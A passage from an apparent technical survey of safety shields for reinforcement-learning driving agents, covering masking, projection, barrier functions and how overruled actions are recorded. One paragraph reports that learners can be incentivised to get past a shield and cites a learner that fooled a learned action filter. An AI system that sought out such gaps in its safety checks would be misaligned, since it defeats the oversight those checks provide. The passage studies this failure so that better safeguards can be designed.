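| HACO (Li and colleagues) | 30 | 30,000 | 83% |
| Human-Gated DAgger | 38 | 50,000 | 4% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 77 | 50,000 | 64% |
| Learner with collision penalty | 2,768 | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| Learner with collision limit | 1,840 | 1,000,000 | 73% |

The person drove for 8,316 of HACO's 30,000 steps, and the training took about 50 minutes. That is very little human work for the result, but the car had 30 collisions, about one every 100 seconds, and the obstacles it can hit include other vehicles. A human guardian in a simulator knows that nobody will get hurt and may be less careful than an instructor on a road. Still, training with this guardian had far more collisions than training with Zoon's shields, which had none in a much simpler task.

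Human reaction time is part of the problem, because a guardian who takes one second to respond at 10 m/s lets the car travel another 10 m. The delay also interferes with learning, since the learner may already be correcting its mistake when the person takes over. Li and colleagues found that a fixed penalty for every intervention taught the car to stay at the starting point. They solved this by making the penalty depend on how much the learner's action differed from the person's, and applying it only at the start of each intervention.

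The trained car also learned the guardian's habits. Guardians usually rescued it by slowing down, so it learned to drive slowly and give way often at junctions. Each experiment had only one participant, with three repetitions of the main experiment, so a car trained with another guardian might drive differently.

#### Newer methods with less human effort

Later research has mostly tried to learn more from each intervention. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) continues HACO's approach of inferring the value of actions from what the person does, and *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) treats interventions as evidence of the person's preferences. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) reports needing less expert help than Proxy Value Propagation in MetaDrive. The expert in that comparison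 was a program that had been trained for 20 million steps and intervened automatically, so the reduction may differ with a human, who gets tired and reacts late.

*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) returns to guidance from a person with a steering wheel, but trains two policies. One follows the person's guidance, and the other learns from a reward that includes a penalty of 5 for each collision. The system switches between them during training. This could help with the timid driving that Li and colleagues observed, because the second policy can discover faster ways to drive that the person never demonstrated.

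## Connecting the two models to the learning algorithm

The checker and the proposer have to be connected to the training loop. A shield can act before the learner chooses a pedal setting, by removing settings from the list, or afterward, by changing the chosen setting before it reaches the car.

### Four arrangements

In the pseudocode, `check(s, a)` is the checker, `propose(s)` is the proposer and `Q(s, a)` is the learner's rating of an action.

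Masking removes the unsafe actions before the learner chooses:

```
safe = all actions a with check(s, a) = 1
with probability ε:  a = random action from safe
otherwise:           a = action in safe with the highest Q(s, a)
carry out a
```

The Bellman update needs the same mask, so that its max term covers only the safe actions in the next state. Suppose full throttle has an estimated value of 3.0 in that state, but the checker rejects it and the best safe action has an estimated value of 2.2. With a discount factor of 0.95, an update without the mask includes 0.76 of future reward that the car can never collect.

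With a ranked list, the learner submits its k best actions and the shield takes the first safe one:

```
for a in the learner's k best actions, best first:
    if check(s, a) = 1:  carry out a and stop
carry out propose(s)
```

With replacement, the learner submits a single action:

```
a = the learner's choice
if check(s, a) = 0:
    a = propose(s)          (or a random safe action)
carry out a
```

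Projection looks for the smallest change that makes the action safe:

```
a = the learner's choice
if check(s, a) = 0:
    a = the safe action nearest to a
carry out a
```

Finding the "nearest" action requires a measure of distance between actions, which is obvious for pedal settings but not for a list such as "stay in lane, move left, move right".

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 36 m. If acceleration and braking rise in proportion to the pedal setting, up to 3 m/s² and 8 m/s² respectively, Zoon's braking-distance check approves every setting up to 0.4 and rejects 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The learner's ratings are still rough, and they rank 1.0 first, 0.8 second and 0.2 third. The proposer always suggests full braking.

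| Arrangement | Setting carried out | Speed after 1.5 s | Reward | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 1.0 | 14.5 m/s | 0.58 | 0 |
| Masking | 0.2 | 10.9 m/s | 0.44 | 11 |
| Ranked list of three | 0.2 | 10.9 m/s | 0.44 | 3 |
| Ranked list of two | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Replacement, random safe action | any up to 0.4, here −0.6 | 2.8 m/s | 0.11 | up to 11 |
| Replacement, full braking | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
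| Projection | 0.4 | 11.8 m/s | 0.47 | 4 |

Masking and a ranked list produce the same action if the list is long enough to include a safe one. A list of two is too short here, so the car brakes to a stop. Projection gives the highest speed of the shielded arrangements, although the learner ranks 0.2 above 0.4.

The arrangements also differ in what the car experiences early in training, when the learner picks settings at random. With masking or random replacement, the car uses each of the eight safe settings 12.5% of the time. Replacement by full braking changes all three unsafe choices to −1.0, so the car brakes fully in 36% of such decisions. Projection changes them to 0.4, the edge of the safe range, so the car gathers far more experience there than at any other safe setting.

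With a continuous pedal, projection would set it to about 0.49, at the edge of the safe range, which leaves no safety margin. If the vehicle ahead really has stopped, only full braking will be safe at the next decision. Krasowski and colleagues saw this problem in their experiments, where a few unsafe choices in a row left the learner with very few safe actions. They also found that small rounding errors could make a projected action unsafe, and they suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the boundary.

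### Computing the shield from a written rule

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced both *preemptive* shields, which act before the learner chooses an action, and *post-posed* shields, which act afterwards. Masking is preemptive, while ranked lists, replacement and projection are post-posed. A post-posed shield can also protect a trained policy, and the learner needs no information about the shield.

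Zoon wrote the checker by hand, but Alshiekh and colleagues have a program compute it:

1. The designer writes the safety rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so G(level < 100) requires a water tank never to reach 100 litres.
2. The designer describes roughly what the environment can do. The description needs no probabilities, but it must include everything that could really happen.
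3. The program combines the two into a game. The environment makes a move, such as changing the water level, and the system answers with an action. The system loses if the rule is ever broken.
4. The program finds the *winning region*, which contains the states from which the system can avoid losing forever. It starts with all states that satisfy the rule. It then removes any state where the environment has a move that leaves the system no action leading back into the set, and repeats this until nothing changes.
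5. The shield allows every action that is certain to keep the system in the winning region, and no others.

In their example, a valve lets up to 2 litres per second into the tank and has to stay open for at least three seconds, during which the outflow may be zero. Opening the valve when the tank holds 94 litres could therefore fill it to 100, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. The game has 602 states, and the program built the shield in less than a second. In the car-following task, the winning region would consist of the speeds and gaps from which full braking still prevents a collision.

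If the environment does something that the description excludes, the game counts as won and the shield guarantees nothing from then on. Krasowski and colleagues also point out that the method suits only small models with a finite number of states, because the computation needed to build the shield grows exponentially.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid computing the whole shield in advance. Between decisions, their program analyses only the states that the learner could reach next, and calculates the risk of each action over a limited number of steps. It blocks actions that are much riskier than the safest one, so at least one action always remains. They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. The program has no upper limit on its computing time, so the learner must be able to wait for the result, which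 a car on a motorway can't do unless it has a stored emergency plan.

#### Effects on learning

A shield and its environment together form a new Markov decision process, so a learning algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best policy without a shield will also find the best policy the shield allows. Alshiekh and colleagues give two conditions for this result. If the safety rule depends on the past, such as how long a valve has been open, the learner must also have that information. If no action on a ranked list is safe, the shield must choose a substitute with fixed probabilities. Zoon's braking-distance check meets the first condition because it uses only the current speed and gap.

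In the driving experiment, a car had to circle a block on a map of 480 by 480 pixels. A deep Q-network chose among eight headings, and the shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. The map had no other traffic, so the experiment provides little evidence about the harder part of road safety.

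The results elsewhere were mixed. For the water tank, learners found the best policy with or without a shield, but much faster with one. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. This prevented every violation but didn't change the score. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only a learner that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for overruled ones found the shortest route. Learners that submitted one action, or received penalties, learned a worse route.

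### The Munich comparison

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two standard control problems, neither of which involves driving. In one, a motor balances a pendulum upright. In the other, a simulated drone that moves only in a vertical plane must hover at a fixed point while random disturbances push it. On each task, every shield used the same precomputed set of safe states, so any differences came from the choice of masking, replacement or projection.

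They trained five learners ten times each. One was a deep Q-network like Zoon's. Two used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly; one of these chose from a list of actions and the other used continuous actions. The last two, TD3 and SAC, also used continuous actions. They measured reward, safety violations and the overrule rate.

No shielded learner violated the safety limits. Without a shield, the three learners with continuous actions still had violation rates of 94% to 96% on the drone task after training. Most arrangements solved the pendulum task, so their results on it differed little. The table shows the average reward on the drone task after training, where values closer to zero are better.

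| Learning algorithm | Masking | Replacement, random safe action | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | −0.15 | about −0.06 | −0.09 |
| PPO, list of actions | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.34 |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.43 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
| TD3 | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.25 |

With SAC, replacement scored −0.15 with an overrule rate of 5%, and projection scored −0.20 with a rate of 52%. Replacement was best on average, but masking was ahead with TD3 and projection was ahead with continuous PPO. Some scores had standard deviations of 0.16, so the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence of a real difference.

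A fixed penalty for each overruled action also helped on average. With continuous PPO and random replacement, it raised the reward from −0.39 to −0.28 and cut the overrule rate from 23% to 10%, but with TD3 the reward fell slightly, from −0.19 to −0.21. Together with the grid-world result, this suggests that designers should test a penalty on their own task.

The safety result doesn't depend on the task, so it carries over to driving wherever the checker is correct, but the ranking of the arrangements may not carry over. A hovering drone gets the most reward near a point that is also safe, so a random safe action reduces its reward only slightly. A car gets more reward the faster it goes, which encourages it to drive near the edge of the safe range, and a random safe action may be full braking with another car close behind. Neither test task involved other moving agents.

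There is little direct evidence from driving. Krasowski and colleagues cite two studies that compare masking with projection. In a cruise-control study by Brosowsky and others, a learner with masking improved slightly faster than one with projection. In a study by Wang, a car with masking reached its goal less often than one with projection, but the car with masking had only three actions to choose from.

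### Continuous steering and throttle

A real car's pedals and steering can take any value within a range, so a checker can't test every action separately. Masking instead needs a description of the whole safe range. Krasowski and colleagues rescale the learner's output to fit that range. In the example, the safe pedal range runs from −1 to 0.49, so an output of 1.0 becomes 0.49, and an output of 0, which would normally mean coasting, becomes gentle braking at about −0.26. Their version also requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range. Here, that would shrink the safe range to between −0.49 and 0.49 and rule out hard braking, so their version is poorly suited to a car.

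#### A safety layer with a formula

Projection suits continuous actions better, and Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, reduced it to a few lines of arithmetic. Their *safety layer* sits behind the learner's network and watches a safety signal c that must not exceed a limit C. It assumes that the signal changes in proportion to the action:

c(next state) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

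A small neural network learns g(s), the effect of the action on the signal, from recorded experience. If the predicted value is above C, the layer changes the action to

a\* = a − m · g(s), where m = ( c(s) + g(s) · a − C ) / ( g(s) · g(s) )

This is the nearest action for which the prediction equals C.

For the car, the signal can be the number of metres by which it would fall short of the room it needs after the step, with a limit of 0. In the example, the signal is −4.75 m after coasting, and near that point it rises by 9 m per unit of pedal. The predicted signal at full throttle is 4.25 m, so m is 4.25/81 = 0.052 and the layer reduces the pedal from 1.0 to 0.53. The true limit for the pedal is 0.49. At 0.53 the car is about 0.35 m short, because the formula is linear but braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A designer would have to add a margin for this error.

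The published formula starts from the signal's current value and predicts no change when the action is zero. But a coasting car covers 15 m in one step, so the calculation above corrects the formula by starting from the signal's value after coasting.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, such as steering a spaceship between walls. It prevented every violation in ten training runs per task. On the two spaceship tasks, only the learner with the layer learned to reach the target. Penalties near the walls did not prevent violations. But the network first had to learn g(s) from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and some episodes could end in a violation. A car would need a simulator or a test track for that stage.

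The formula also assumes that only one limit matters at a time. A car with a lorry ahead and another vehicle close behind has two limits, and braking helps with one but makes the other worse. The layer corrects only for the limit that requires the larger value of m.

#### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A *control barrier function* is a formula for a safety margin h that is zero or positive in safe states. The shield requires

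h(next state) ≥ (1 − λ) · h(present state)

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the margin can shrink by at most a fifth per step. A solver then finds the steering and acceleration closest to the learner's choice that satisfy this condition for every obstacle at once.

Krasowski and colleagues report that Cheng and others used barrier functions for car-following. A neural network learned to predict the shield's corrections, so often no further correction from the solver was needed. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested such a filter on an undertrained driving policy. In four traffic scenarios, the car averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions per 30-second run without the filter, and none with it.

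A condition that covers only the next step can still fail, as Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) show in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. Suppose h is the gap, λ is 0.2, and a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s with a decision every 0.1 s. The car covers 2 m per step, so the condition requires no braking until the gap falls to 10 m, but the car needs 25 m to stop at 8 m/s². The solver then has no solution, and the guarantee no longer holds.

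Xu and colleagues solve this with a program that simulates every vehicle braking fully along its route to a standstill and uses the smallest margin on the way as h. If the car starts in a safe state, full braking satisfies the new condition, so a solution always exists. With λ = 1, the test is the same as in model predictive shielding, but the program replaces a failing action with the nearest one that passes instead of with full braking. The solver uses a linear approximation of the condition, so its answer may violate the condition itself. The program checks each answer against the exact condition, tries up to three repairs if it fails, and brakes if they all fail.

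They tested the method in simulation on maps of a German roundabout and junction, with up to 16 cars that controlled both acceleration and steering. The filter prevented all collisions, while existing filters had collisions, lost their guarantee or braked fully far more often. In recorded roundabout traffic with 1,264 human-driven vehicles over 115 km, the shielded policies had no collisions and a median travel time 14% shorter than the human drivers'. The guarantee assumes that all cars cooperate and broadcast their positions and routes by radio without delay, so it does not apply to ordinary mixed traffic.

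Solving for many vehicles at once can be slow, so Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, used a barrier function only as a reward and didn't block any actions. At a simulated junction with small model cars, this worked better than rewards based on distance or time to collision. A later study by Xu and colleagues weakens that result. On familiar maps, policies with a one-step barrier reward had 0.71 collisions per kilometre, compared with 0.86 for a time-to-collision reward, but on unfamiliar maps they did worse (1.61 compared with 1.27). A reward that looked ahead to a standstill reduced collisions to 0.05 per kilometre on familiar maps and 0.59 on unfamiliar ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from looking further ahead, and even with the best reward, a filter would be needed to prevent the remaining collisions.

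Physical tests are rare. Krasowski and colleagues list one by Kochdumper and others, who combined projection with reachable sets and tested the method on a small model race car.

### Choosing an arrangement

The choice between masking and a fallback depends mostly on the number of possible actions and the speed of the check. Masking needs one check per action, which takes almost no time with Zoon's formula but is slow when each check requires planning a path, as in the Munich highway study. A fallback needs only one check, regardless of the number of actions.

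The best way to correct unsafe actions also depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning, TD3 and SAC can learn from actions that their current policy did not choose, but PPO is designed on the assumption that its training data comes from its current policy. Replacement and projection violate this assumption, and projection can also bias the updates because it maps many different choices to the same executed action. In theory, masking should therefore suit PPO best, but PPO did better with random replacement in the drone test.

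Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a suitable barrier function or planner already exists, because it was the hardest approach to implement and often had numerical problems. Xu and colleagues' work makes projection more attractive for steering, where full braking at every intervention would be a serious drawback.

| Situation | Arrangement | Main cost or condition |
|---|---|---|
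| Short list of actions, fast check | Masking | The learning update needs the mask too |
| Short list of actions, policy already trained | Ranked list | The policy must rate several actions, and the list must be long enough |
| Slow check or very little time to decide | Replacement by a fallback | The car may brake hard often |
| Continuous actions, barrier function available | Projection, with a fallback if the solver fails | A solver has to run at every step |
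| Continuous actions, no barrier function | Replacement by a fallback | The learner gets less practice near the limits |
| PPO or a similar algorithm | Masking or replacement, after testing both | With replacement, training should use the learner's own choice, not the substitute |

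## What the learner records when its action is overruled

Q-learning stores each decision as a state, an action, a reward and a next state. When the shield overrules the learner, the action the learner chose differs from the one the car carries out. Suppose the learner chooses full throttle, but the shield brakes at −0.6 instead. After 1.5 seconds the car is doing 7.5 m/s, which earns a reward of 0.3. The program has to determine which of the two actions to store with that reward.

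Krasowski and colleagues list four options. The program can record the chosen action, record the chosen action with a penalty, record the executed action (the one the car carried out), or store two records, one for the executed action and one for the chosen action with a penalty. Zoon proposes two more. One adds a fabricated experience in which the overruled action ended in a collision. The other changes the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces.

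If the best value in the next state is 3 and the discount factor is 0.95, the ordinary target is 0.3 + 0.95 × 3 = 3.15. The table shows the target under each option, using an example penalty of 0.5.

| What the program stores | Target for full throttle | Target for braking at −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | 3.15 | none |
| Chosen action with penalty | 2.65 | none |
| Executed action | none | 3.15 |
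| Executed action, and chosen action with penalty | 2.65 | 3.15 |
| Executed action, and fabricated collision | −1 | 3.15 |
| Executed action, with changed loss | none, but training pushes its value down | 3.15 |

If the current estimate for full throttle is 2.0 and the learning rate is 0.1, crediting the chosen action raises the estimate to 2.115, while recording a fabricated collision lowers it to 1.7.

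### Crediting the chosen action

While the shield is on, this record is accurate, because choosing full throttle in that state leads to a speed of 7.5 m/s. But the learner assigns full throttle the same value as braking at −0.6, since both have the same result. Training therefore doesn't discourage it from proposing full throttle, and without the shield, the same choice causes a crash.

The size of this problem depends on which action the shield substitutes. With a ranked list like Zoon's, the shield carries out the learner's own best safe action, so the learner ends up valuing full throttle as highly as that action. If the shield picks a random safe action or brakes fully, the result is usually worse than the best safe action would have produced, so the learner gradually comes to prefer choosing the best safe action itself.

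Crediting the chosen action is theoretically sound if the shield stays on. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, treat the shield as part of the environment. Like Alshiekh and colleagues, they prove that a shield doesn't stop a learning algorithm from finding the best safe policy. The result applies to the policy and the shield together, so it doesn't guarantee that the policy is safe without the shield.

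In one test by Hunt and colleagues, a car had to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead, using camera-like images. An object detector located the vehicles, a formally verified checker tested each action for safety, and the shield replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones. The shielded learner took no unsafe actions in training and finished with a median reward of 967. The same algorithm without a shield took 13,983 unsafe actions and finished with 529. Hunt and colleagues point out that the best policy in this task is also safe and easy to learn, so the gain in reward may not carry over to tasks where speed and safety conflict.

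Crediting the chosen action is also the most common option. In the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, nine of the general-purpose methods use it, six add a penalty and two credit the executed action. Masking doesn't require a decision between these options, because the chosen action is always executed.

### Crediting the executed action

If the program records braking as the action, the stored data accurately describes how the car moves, whether or not a shield is present. Krasowski and colleagues consider this a better fit for Q-learning and similar algorithms than for PPO. However, the memory then contains nothing about full throttle in that state.

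*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyzes several algorithms and shows that the Q-learning equations have the same solution with or without the modifications. A Q-learner that updates the value of the executed action therefore targets the policy that would be best without the shield. This seems ideal if someone will later remove the shield, because the learner would not come to rely on it.

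However, Q-learning is only certain to reach that solution if the learner keeps trying every action in every state. A correct shield blocks every dangerous action, so the learner never sees what those actions do, as it sometimes would with a human supervisor who reacts too late. The neural network then estimates the value of full throttle close behind another car entirely from states where full throttle was allowed and earned a high reward. This estimate will often be too high, and unless the update is masked, it also inflates the targets for earlier states.

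Other algorithms adapt to the shield. Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning, updates its estimates with the value of the next action taken instead of the best one available. If it uses the action the car carried out, it learns the true value of driving with the shield on. It may then prefer states where the shield interferes less. In traffic, this could mean keeping a longer gap, which is harmless, or seeking out situations that the checker misjudges. Langlois and Everitt also show that algorithms that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward have an incentive to choose actions that get past the shield. They cite an experiment by Saunders and others in which a learner found inputs that fooled a learned action filter. A checker based on a fixed formula is harder to fool this way only where the formula is correct.

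### Teaching the learner what the shield would refuse

Zoon wanted the car to drive safely without its shield after training, so the learner had to know which actions to avoid. It could not learn this if only the executed action was credited.

#### Fabricated experiences

When the shield overrules an action, the program stores the executed action as usual and adds a second record. This record contains the current state, the overruled action, a reward of −1 and a marker that the episode has ended, although the car's real episode continues. The marker removes future rewards from the target, leaving exactly −1. The overruled action was never executed, so it has no next state. The program fills that field with a copy of the current state, which the update ignores.

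Speed rewards are never negative, so the return from any collision-free drive is at least 0. Because an overruled action has a value of −1, it ranks below every action that leads to safe driving once the estimates are accurate. The learning algorithm needs no change because it processes the made-up crash like a real one.

#### A changed loss function

The ordinary loss is the average squared difference between the targets y and the network's estimates ŷ. Zoon adds a term:

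Loss = (1/n) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ · Σᵢ [ Oᵢ · exp(βŷᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βŷⱼ) ]

Here n is the number of actions, and Oᵢ is 1 if the shield would overrule action i and 0 otherwise. The fraction is a *softmax*, which turns the estimates into positive shares that add up to 1, giving higher estimates larger shares. The added term is the total share of the unsafe actions. λ (lambda) sets the weight of this term relative to the squared error, and β (beta) sets how strongly the shares favour the top-ranked actions.

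For example, suppose the network estimates values of 3.0 for an unsafe action and 2.5 and 1.0 for two safe ones. With β = 1, the unsafe action's share is 0.57, and it falls to 0.23 if that action's estimate drops to 1.5. With β = 5, the same change reduces the share from 0.92 to 0.007, so the term almost disappears once the unsafe action no longer ranks first.

This term only requires the unsafe action to rank low, whereas a fabricated experience assigns it a particular value. The term also covers every action the shield would reject in that state, not just the one the learner chose. One drawback, shared with masking, is that the program has to check all eleven pedal settings. Another is that the term can distort the estimates for safe actions, because raising them also reduces the unsafe share.

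#### Results on the single lane

Zoon compared the two methods in the traffic task, using the braking-distance checker, and also trained a learner that used neither method. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the five policies trained in each setting.

| Method in training | Shield in the test | Collisions per km | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated experiences | Removed | 0.0 | 6.0 ± 0.4 m/s |
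| Changed loss | Removed | 0.0 | 7.0 ± 0.2 m/s |
| Neither | Removed | 1.1 ± 1.8 | 5.2 ± 3.6 m/s |
| Neither | Kept | 0.0 | 6.5 ± 0.7 m/s |

Both methods taught the car to avoid collisions by itself. Without them, it crashed about once every 900 m once its shield was removed. The large standard deviations are consistent with its values for unsafe actions being guesses. Zoon suggests that some of these policies may have always picked unsafe actions and others never.

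The overrule rate differed in the same way during training. With either method, it rose slightly as the learner found that driving faster increased its reward, and then fell. It stayed lower throughout with fabricated experiences than with the other method. With neither method, the shield was overruling about one action in three by the end of training. A car trained this way is safe with the shield on, but about a third of its decisions depend on the shield being right.

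The changed loss produced the fastest cars, but in one training run an invalid calculation made the loss "not a number", and the learner learned nothing. Zoon replaced that run, so the 7.0 m/s figure comes from five successes in six attempts. Exponentials of large numbers often cause this error, and subtracting the highest estimate from every estimate before calculating the shares usually prevents it. Zoon used fabricated experiences for the main experiments because they worked consistently, but expects the changed loss to be better if someone fixes the fault.

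The difference of 1 m/s is large compared with the variation between runs, although five runs on one road are limited evidence. The zeros also cover at most about 90 km of slow driving for fabricated experiences and 105 km for the changed loss. They show that the policies learned something about danger, but they don't justify removing the shield from a car on a public road.

### A separate memory for collisions

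Two years before Zoon, Nageshrao and colleagues used a similar kind of fabricated experience in their highway system at Ford. They store it in a separate *collision buffer*. Their procedure for each decision is as follows:

1. If the safety check rejects the chosen action, store the state and action in the collision buffer with the reward for a collision, and replace the action with a safe one.
2. Carry out the action.
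3. If the car crashes anyway, store the executed action in the collision buffer too. Otherwise, store it in the safe buffer with its real reward and next state.
4. Train the network on a batch drawn from both buffers. For records from the collision buffer, the target is the collision reward alone.

Separate buffers keep dangerous examples in the training data when they become rare. If 2% of the records in a single buffer are dangerous, more than half of random batches of 32 will contain none of them.

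*Prioritised experience replay* addresses the same problem by replaying records more often if the network's estimate was far from the target. Nageshrao and colleagues found that separate buffers produced a marginally better policy than prioritised replay. They attribute this to the clear division between safe and unsafe records. Such a small difference is weak evidence that separate buffers improve learning, but they are also simpler to program.

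The Ford design keeps using the collision buffer after training. The trained policy drives with the safety check on, the program adds each newly overruled action to the buffer, and the network trains further at a lower learning rate. Over 30,000 simulated episodes, the number of overruled actions stayed constant without this extra training and fell with it, but never reached zero. Nageshrao and colleagues suggest that the network's approximation errors and the rigidity of the safety rules may be the reasons.

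### Why policy-gradient updates become biased

In algorithms such as PPO, the network gives each action a preference, a number that it converts into a probability. After each decision, a *policy-gradient* update raises or lowers the preference for the action according to its *advantage*, which is how much better the result was than the policy's average in that state. This works only if the update adjusts the preference for the action that the policy chose.

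Suppose the policy chooses full throttle 50% of the time, coasting 30% and full braking 20%. The shield replaces full throttle with full braking, so the car brakes 70% of the time. Coasting has a return of 3 and full braking has a return of 2, so the average return is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.3. The advantage is 0.7 when the car coasts and −0.3 when it brakes. For simple policies like this one, the average change in each action's preference is proportional to how often that action is credited, multiplied by its advantage.

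| Action | Change if the chosen action gets the credit | Change if the executed action gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Full throttle | 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.15 | 0 |
| Coasting | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Full braking | 0.2 × (−0.3) = −0.06 | 0.7 × (−0.3) = −0.21 |

Crediting the chosen action gives the learner the correct direction for improving the shielded car. If it credits the executed action instead, the preference for full throttle stays unchanged and every intervention is attributed to braking, although the policy chose to brake only 20% of the time. More data would not remove this error, because it is in the average.

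Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, prove the corresponding result for projection with continuous actions. In simplified notation, the correct update is the average of

∇ log π(chosen action) × advantage of the executed action

where ∇ log π is the direction in which the network's settings must change to make an action more likely. Using the executed action in the first factor would also cause a technical problem. Projection moves a whole range of unsafe pedal settings to a single point at the edge of the safe range, so the probability density there becomes infinite and the formula breaks down. The policy's density for the chosen action has no such spike.

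The correction therefore requires the program to store both actions. For Q-learning, Gros and colleagues recommend picking the highest-valued safe action, as masking does, instead of using projection. Their only experiment used a simple simulated system with two state variables, but the argument for crediting the chosen action doesn't depend on the task.

#### Policies that output a single action

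Some algorithms, including TD3, train a policy network that outputs one exact action instead of probabilities. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the value of actions, and the slope of that estimate determines which way training adjusts the policy's action. For example, if the slope for the pedal is positive, the policy learns to press harder.

Projection breaks this link, because pressing the pedal harder has no effect beyond the safe limit. Gros and colleagues correct the update by multiplying the critic's slope by a matrix M, which removes the directions that the safety limit blocks. Suppose the slope is 0.2 for steering and 0.5 for the pedal, and the shield is limiting only the pedal. If the two controls don't affect each other's limits, the corrected slope is 0.2 for steering and 0 for the pedal. Without the correction, the policy would keep moving towards higher pedal settings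 that the shield blocks.

The corrected update is unbiased, but if the policy proposes full throttle and the limit is 0.49, the pedal slope is zero and nothing moves the proposal back into the safe range. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls the cause *action aliasing*, meaning that many unsafe actions become the same safe action and earn the same reward.

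They compare two designs. One treats the shield as part of the environment and credits the outcome to the action the learner chose. Its critic should learn that every setting above 0.49 has the same value, so its slope there should be zero. The other treats the shield as part of the policy and calculates the effect of projection exactly, as Gros and colleagues do. The two designs produce identical updates for algorithms that choose actions at random and learn only the values of states, but they differ for algorithms like TD3. A learned critic is never perfectly flat, and its small errors can be enough to make the policy start changing again, while the exact calculation always gives a gradient of zero in the blocked direction.

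The experiments supported this explanation. Markgraf and colleagues trained TD3 on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone, managing a building's energy use and steering around obstacles. On the harder tasks, several runs failed to learn when the shield was part of the policy, but none did when it was part of the environment.

#### Penalties that restore a direction

A penalty that grows with the size of the correction gives the policy a slope to follow. A common choice is

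penalty = w · (chosen action − executed action)²

With w = 1 and a limit of 0.49, the penalty is 0.26 for choosing 1.0 and only 0.012 for choosing 0.6, so the learner benefits from moving closer to the safe range. A fixed penalty would be 0.5 in both cases.

When the shield is part of the environment, the program subtracts the penalty from the reward. When the shield is part of the policy, this subtraction wouldn't restore the missing slope, so Markgraf and colleagues test two alternatives. The first adds the squared distance to the policy's loss, which moves the chosen action only to the edge of the safe range. The second trains an extra critic to predict all future penalties, which can move the action well inside the range.

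The extra critic worked better on the pendulum, drone and energy tasks, while the added loss worked better for steering around obstacles, where the best route passes close to danger. Fast car-following is most like the obstacle task, because the highest speeds lie near the limit. With the better of the two remedies, putting the shield in the policy matched or beat putting it in the environment on every task, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

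Penalties helped on average in the earlier Munich comparison too, but they can do harm. In principle, a penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, because a learner that always proposes the best safe action is never penalised. But a policy that varies its actions at random will sometimes cross the limit, and it can avoid the penalty by staying further from the limit. This may be why every remedy slightly reduced the performance of the randomised policies in the obstacle task. On the pendulum, large values of w also made TD3 much worse when the program subtracted the penalty from the reward.

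### When a false alarm becomes a memory

Fabricated collisions are unreliable when the checker is over-cautious, as Zoon's is. When two vehicles are both travelling at 25 m/s, Zoon's checker rejects holding speed for the rear one if the gap is less than about 87 m, while the RSS formula with the same braking and response time would allow even full throttle at 57 m. If the gap is 80 m, the program therefore records that holding speed caused a crash.

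The stored value can be far too low. If the car's maximum speed is 25 m/s and it could hold that speed for a full episode of twenty decisions, the discounted return would be 12.8, but the fabricated experience gives a target of −1. A neural network also spreads this value to similar states and actions, so the car may become even more cautious than the checker.

A shield that blocks a safe action slows the car only while the shield is on. Training on fabricated experiences makes the policy itself avoid that action, even after someone removes the shield or installs a better checker. The trained car no longer explores, so it is unlikely to discover that the action was safe. More training on the same memory would not help either, because the false records stay in it. Zoon's training produces at most 40,000 records, including fabricated ones, and the memory holds 50,000.

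The learner trains on the same false alarms with either the changed loss or the penalties. The changed loss may do less damage, because it lowers an action's rank without recording a crash that never happened. That could explain part of why policies trained with it drove faster in Zoon's comparison, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of false alarms from other causes. The gaps the policies kept to the vehicle ahead don't show whether false alarms contributed, because most were large, including some from policies trained without a shield.

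Extra training after deployment can make the problem worse. Each false alarm adds an entry to the Ford collision buffer, and nothing in the procedure removes the entry if the action turns out to be safe. A designer could label the fabricated records and run them through each new version of the checker, since every record contains the state and action needed for the test. The program could then delete the records whose actions the new checker approves and let the car try those actions again.

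If the shield will stay on permanently, the learner doesn't need to learn which actions the shield blocks. Masking, or crediting the executed action with a masked update, keeps that knowledge in the checker, where an engineer can correct it. Fabricated experiences and the changed loss are more useful if the car may have to drive without the shield, or if frequent interventions would be a problem.

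## Measuring whether the shield speeds up or slows down learning

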